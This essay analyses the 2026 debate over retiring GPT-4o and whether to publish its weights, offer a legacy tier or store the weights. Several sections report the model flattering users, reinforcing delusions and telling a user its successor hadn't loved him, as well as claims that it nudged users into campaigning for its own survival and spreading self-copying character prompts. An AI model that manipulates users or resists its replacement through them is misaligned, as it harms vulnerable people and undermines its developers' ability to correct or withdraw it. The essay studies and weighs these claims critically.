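### The proposal to publish GPT-4o's weights

On 7 October 2026 a campaigner who posts on X as BlueBeba proposed what 量子位 translates as "archival open weights" for GPT-4o. Under the proposal, OpenAI would adopt an archive policy for retired models and, since it no longer develops GPT-4o, publish that model's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI would not have to run the model for anyone. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools.

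The idea predates this proposal. The February petition *Save GPT-4o* asked for a release limited to non-commercial research. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, spoke for neurodivergent users in particular and argued that people could preserve and repair the model on their own machines. It had 1,234 signatures the day after the retirement. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Preservation was a minority demand within the campaign, at 4% in Wu's count. According to 量子位, OpenAI has not replied to any of these requests.

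Publishing the weights would end users' dependence on one company's decisions and give outside researchers the version that most needs study, at almost no running cost to OpenAI. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of inconsistency for treating GPT-4o as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to keep private for ever. A model can be both, because published weights would reveal its size and design, and competitors could build on the result of expensive training even if nobody wanted the old chatbot. Mowshowitz, who favours preservation, thinks it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish its retired models because of the trade secrets involved. That reason weakens as a model ages, and GPT-4o is more than two years old.

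The coalition argued that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. The coalition is probably right about those dangers, because much stronger open models already exist. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as apparently competitive with the best American ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but he also wrote that he might accept open weights at Kimi K3's level of added risk. Releasing GPT-4o's weights would add far less risk than that.

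But none of those three ratings measures whether a model flatters a person who is losing touch with reality, which is the fault that matters here. They also predate the version the coalition wants by seven months, and Altman had called that version too sycophantic.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights could expose people who never used the model to its flaws. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. If it were as large as Grok-1, its weights would need about 157 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Most people would therefore use it through a company that hosted it. If OpenAI released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, any maker of companion apps could sell access and market the model on its warmth. OpenAI's routing and parental controls would not come with the weights. A non-commercial licence would forbid selling access,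 but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous services in many countries.

Other people could correct their own copies, as the *Open Source GPT-4o* petition suggests, and some researchers surely would. But the people most at risk have the least reason to want a corrected copy. Someone who believes that only GPT-4o understands them is likely to see a version that disagrees more often as another impostor, as many users saw GPT-5. The weights alone also wouldn't bring back a companion like Rui, who depended on ChatGPT's memory and a long history of conversations as well.

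One objection to releasing a model's weights is that the release cannot be undone. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. If it had published the weights with the update, it could still have fixed ChatGPT, but copies of the flawed version could be in use today. The signatories of the July 2026 letter accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions may be hard to trace, but argue that the benefits of openness, particularly for cyber defence, justify this. Those benefits come from capable models, whereas GPT-4o's supporters value it for reasons other than its capability.

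OpenAI would take less risk by offering a form of access it can end. In *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), the #Keep4o Community asked in May for restored access for paying users or, failing that, a paid "Legacy Tier" with a daily limit on tokens. A limit would be necessary because, at the API prices of November 2025, a subscriber who got 30 replies a day in long conversations would use about $25 worth of GPT-4o a month, more than the $20 Plus subscription. OpenAI could charge accordingly, keep its routing in place and close the tier if the evidence of harm grew stronger. But people who paid extra for GPT-4o would still be using a sycophantic model, and many of them would be those most attached to it.

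The coalition also asked that OpenAI, if it had not decided whether to publish the weights, at least promise not to delete them. Deletion and publication are both irreversible, but a company that stores the weights can still do either later, once the courts and researchers have established more about what GPT-4o did to its users. Such a promise would expose nobody to the flaw and would cost OpenAI little more than a hard drive and the means to guard it. But it would also give campaigners a reason to keep hoping for the model's return, and the study of companion communities found that users who thought a loss could be reversed had more trouble accepting it. OpenAI could limit that effect by also stating who may use the stored model and whether it will ever return to ChatGPT.

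## Is attachment to a flawed model a reason to keep it or to retire it?

A company can store a model's weights without deciding whether people attached to the model should be able to keep using it. Campaigners treated users' attachment to GPT-4o as a reason to keep the model, while an OpenAI employee treated it as a reason to retire it.

### roon's argument

On 6 November 2025, the staff member, who posts on X as roon, wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." He later deleted the post. Wu, who quotes it, confirmed roon's job from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

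VentureBeat gives the fullest account of his reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's ratings, which rewarded answers that pleased them. The model came to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, which could feel like care in the short term. People who felt soothed used it more, and the more they used it, the readier they were to defend it, a cycle VentureBeat calls a "loyalty loop". On this view, the campaign to save GPT-4o was a symptom of the fault, because the model had led its users to resist its retirement, whether or not it intended to.

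According to VentureBeat, roon later apologised for the phrasing but stood by the reasoning. But the #keep4o movement reports that in February 2026, days before the model's removal, he posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which a heckler begs to keep 4o. When someone warned him about the reaction, the movement says, he replied that he loved "kicking the hornets nest".

Roon's view of the model's users was less dismissive than the slogan. *AI Craziness Additional Suicide Lawsuits and the Fate of GPT* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes another post in which he described many messages from severely depressed people. They told him that talking to a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, was keeping them from somewhere darker. He thought this was probably good unless it displaced something better in the long term, which nobody could judge from a distance.

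### The case against calling it a symptom

Adults ordinarily decide for themselves which comforts are worth the risks. One user quoted by Lai compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The #keep4o movement makes the same complaint on behalf of disabled and neurodivergent users. It argues that these users relied on GPT-4o to help them think and deal with other people, and that words like "addiction" describe their support as though it were an illness.

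The movement backs this with its own survey of 604 people. According to the survey, 47% had therapists who viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none had a therapist who viewed it negatively. These numbers are weak evidence because campaigners ran the survey, respondents reported their therapists' opinions second-hand, and the press release applies the 47% to all respondents in one place and only to "accessibility users" in another. The survey does show that some people had practical reasons for wanting the model that were unrelated to praise.

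The argument from autonomy is weaker where people can't see the risk they are taking. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were about as likely to call a flattering chatbot objective as one that disagreed with them. The argument also doesn't cover harm to others, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son allegedly killed her after ChatGPT had confirmed his suspicions. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Tangermann, thinks the real difficulty is that people want self-destructive things and companies profit from supplying them. But that is true of many things adults can legally buy, and it would justify clearer warnings before it justified a ban.

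A second objection to roon's argument is that it leaves protesters no way to answer. If protest shows that a model has manipulated its users, every further complaint counts against them. A company that reasoned this way could withdraw any popular product and treat the outcry as proof that it was right.

Protest can still be evidence of manipulation, but its strength depends on how often people protest when nobody has manipulated them. Suppose manipulation and ordinary liking seem equally likely at first. If 90% of manipulated users would protest, and 60% of users who simply liked the product would, a protest raises the probability of manipulation only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the protest rate among users who weren't manipulated can't be very low. Developers who use GPT-4.1 through the API, most of whom have no romantic attachment to it, have also demanded that OpenAI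 keep their model.

The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. OpenAI gave individual users no notice in August 2025, and complaining about that was fair even if GPT-4o's flattery had prompted the complaint.

The third objection is that OpenAI cultivated the bond. When it launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. The #keep4o movement reports that he said on a 29 October 2025 livestream that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and that he answered "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. OpenAI announced the retirement three months later. The next day, according to the movement, an OpenAI employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach.

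*The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model* (2026), an essay drafted with AI help, takes this objection furthest. It blames the training signals OpenAI chose, since the model did what they rewarded, and argues that calling an attachment the result of manipulation doesn't cancel what is owed to the attached person. This seems right, and it reverses roon's argument. If OpenAI's training did manipulate people into depending on GPT-4o, the company owes them more care when it takes the model away than it would owe satisfied customers, though that doesn't mean it has to keep the model available.

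### Influence or ordinary loyalty?

The loyalty loop alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because good products create one too. A good bakery's customers, for example, like the bread, come back, and sign a petition when the landlord raises the rent. Other observations could distinguish between the explanations.

| Observation | If GPT-4o's answers produced the campaign | If users were simply loyal |
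|---|---|---|
| Who first brings up resisting retirement in a conversation | The model, unasked | The user |
| Who words the protest | Largely the model | Largely the user |
| What users think of the flaw | They deny it or repeat the model's defence of it | Many admit it |
| What happens after access ends | Interest fades as the conversations stop | The demand continues |
| Withdrawal of models less prone to flattery | Little protest | Similar complaints |

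Users' conversations with the model are the best evidence, but few are public. ChatGPT told Austin Gordon that the newer version hadn't loved him the way it did. A claim like that gives a user a reason to resist a replacement, whether or not it mentions a campaign to keep the old model.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious character in a chatbot. The cases multiplied at the start of April 2025, just after the late March update to GPT-4o, and almost all of them seemed to have begun with ChatGPT. Users typically introduced the character on Reddit with a long manifesto the chatbot had written, then started a project, such as a website, a quasi-religious text about spirals, a prompt for producing similar characters in other people's chats, or a campaign for AI rights. By July, some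 users were posting only comments written by the chatbot.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases reached the project stage, a high share given the effort involved. If these accounts are accurate, long conversations with GPT-4o led some people to spread its words and advocate for it. Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return, and doubts that this was luck.

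But Lopez was looking for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the cases can't show how common it was among GPT-4o's users or in #Keep4o. The people in these cases also differ somewhat from the campaigners. The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were heavy drug use, mental illness or neurodivergence, and an interest in mysticism, while sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to matter. In Wu's data, the campaigners' most common reason for wanting the model was trust, emotional support or a relationship. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed at a total between 2,000 and the tens of thousands, which is tiny compared with ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users but not with the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection. Nobody has checked how much the two groups overlap.

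One reader of Lopez's post objected to the word "parasitic". The reader argued that people who think they have met a conscious being in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, and so are misguided altruists. Leaving out their beliefs, the reader said, is like describing Christianity as a text that uses people to copy itself. Lopez replied that good motives don't make a relationship harmless, and that the chatbots had also inflated these users' sense of their own importance. The reader's point matters more for #Keep4o, because people can discuss a false belief about a model with the person who holds it, which they can't do with a symptom.

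Some evidence suggests that defenders of GPT-4o used a chatbot to write their texts. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user defended the model's flattery as a "calibrated reaction". The post ends by offering to write a "bonus" version in an edgier tone, which is plainly a chatbot's offer to the person who pasted it. Another user asked the poster to stop spamming the thread with such texts. Mowshowitz also notes that some advocates repeatedly posted GPT-4o's answers word for word.

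These are anecdotes, and people who like chatbots use them for writing, so using AI for a text doesn't prove that the AI gave its author the opinion. Many posts in Lai's collection don't read like a chatbot's work ("Thanks, OPENAI, for 4o back to us!"). Lai and Wu sorted posts by content, not by who or what wrote them, so the share of machine-written protest is unknown.

The other observations favour loyalty, though not overwhelmingly. Some defenders conceded the flaw, including a user called Kore, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length. Kore wrote that GPT-4o "isn't the safest model" and needed a stronger spine, but objected to descriptions of its users as mind-controlled zombies and thought the reported tragedies weren't exactly the model's fault.

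After GPT-4o's first removal, Lopez saw many of the affected Reddit users drift back to their old interests, which fits the influence explanation. But Wu found that #Keep4o posting stayed high for some time after the February retirement and then declined gradually, and the main petition was still gaining signatures in October. That looks more like a grievance than the result of the model's influence, although people can stay attached to someone who manipulated them long after contact ends.

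*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, protests the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had no public scandal over flattery like GPT-4o's, yet the post makes nearly the same complaints about an abrupt decision, little transparency and a forced successor. The two protests aren't independent, since the post cites #Keep4o and its submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance as a model.

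GPT-4o's answers probably pushed a minority of its users into defending it, but the evidence does not show that those answers explain the whole campaign. Mowshowitz, who thinks the model is unhealthy for most people, similarly believes that only a very small percentage of its users were "mind controlled" and that most advocates for keeping it were not. OpenAI could test this by counting how often GPT-4o encouraged users, unprompted, to resist its retirement, and comparing that with GPT-5's answers when users talked about losing GPT-4o.

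Such a count would have to allow for any instructions OpenAI gave the model. The #keep4o movement alleges that after the January announcement, the company told GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as positive and safe. Nobody outside the campaign appears to have confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI was also using the model's influence over people, in this case to get them to accept the move.

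### Can a model win protection through its users?

GPT-4o got six more months in ChatGPT because its users protested, whatever had made them attached. This can happen without the model planning it. *Persona Parasitology* distinguishes a character's intentions from the success of the pattern it belongs to. A chatbot character may express only a wish for peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads because it exploits people.

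OpenAI picked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. If a company keeps choosing updates for that reason, it will tend to produce a model that people miss, even if nobody there has thought about retiring it.

But the protection was limited, because OpenAI went ahead with the second removal despite the protests. Lopez worries that future models will learn from text about the first episode that the tactic works, but their training text will also cover the second. The greater risk is a flawed model that remains the default for hundreds of millions of people, because a company would find it much harder to withdraw over their objections. GPT-4o was the default until the day it was first removed.

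### Ways to retire a model people are attached to

Attachment alone doesn't justify either keeping or retiring a model. People can be attached to something that harms them, and a harmful product can leave some of its users unharmed. The decision should depend on how much harm the model does compared with its replacement. Attachment matters more for deciding how to retire a model, and participants in the debate have proposed several ways to do so.

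Longer notice alone would not have satisfied everyone who wanted a fair transition. Nearly half of the posts calling for one in Wu's collection also included the objection that GPT-4o had no equivalent. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to announce an end date and keep to it, which he considered more honest than quietly sending people's messages to another model. But with longer notice, people go on using the flawed model for longer. If GPT-4o raised the rate of suicidal messages by half, which nobody has established, 90 days' notice instead of 15 would have added about 1,000 cases, using the lowest estimate of its daily users and counting some people in more than one week. If GPT-4o was no worse than its replacement, the only downside of longer notice would have been some extra computing for OpenAI.

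Mowshowitz's alternative was limited access, with people able to opt in to GPT-4o, perhaps after a disclaimer, and no hidden switching between models. Research that Lai reviews suggests that people adapt better to changes they can opt into, because they keep some control. A disclaimer is easy to add, but in one experiment warning labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Another user in Mowshowitz's round-up would have kept the model in the API behind a mandatory test of resistance to manipulation. That test would have to predict who will come to harm, and people in a manic episode may be overconfident about passing it.

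According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI already lets organisations that depend on older models turn some of them back on for a limited transition period while they finish projects and update their tools. GPT-4o is no longer among those models. Individual subscribers who used an older model for a long project would have much the same need.

Wu recommends that companies help users carry established uses over to the new model. Fortune describes users who did this themselves, rebuilding a version of GPT-4o on their own computers through the API. An official tool could export a companion's history and instructions in a form that another model can use, at modest cost, but it would carry over bad relationships along with good ones. Lopez found users sharing files, often at the chatbot's suggestion, that recreated their characters on other companies' models, and the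 new models kept up the same delusions. Lopez offers to archive such characters for people who want to end an unhealthy relationship but are held back by the feeling that they would be destroying somebody.

A company could promise long notice when it retires a model for reasons of cost or fashion, but reserve the right to act immediately when a model is dangerous. OpenAI already has roughly this policy for developers, promising months of notice but allowing faster shutdowns for safety.

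The rule would be difficult to apply to GPT-4o because the same trait can be both a flaw and a reason people are attached to the model. Mowshowitz thinks a safe version is possible but extremely hard to make, since the qualities that made the model unsafe are also the ones people wanted. But in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, friendly answers that disagreed with people kept most of their appeal, which suggests he is somewhat too pessimistic.

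Companies would also be tempted to call every retirement a safety matter. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model* proposes a partial remedy in which developers publish, at every major retirement, what they changed in the reward signals and which behaviours they decided to suppress. That would reveal some trade secrets. A summary of the safety evidence would reveal fewer and give users most of what they need to know.

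OpenAI would then have had to say which kind of retirement GPT-4o's was. In January 2026 it cited low usage and better replacements, which are reasons for an ordinary retirement, and users should get more than 15 days' notice of one. If the real reason was safety, OpenAI should have withdrawn the model in less than 15 days, and it would have had to explain why it kept selling access for six months after admitting that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion.
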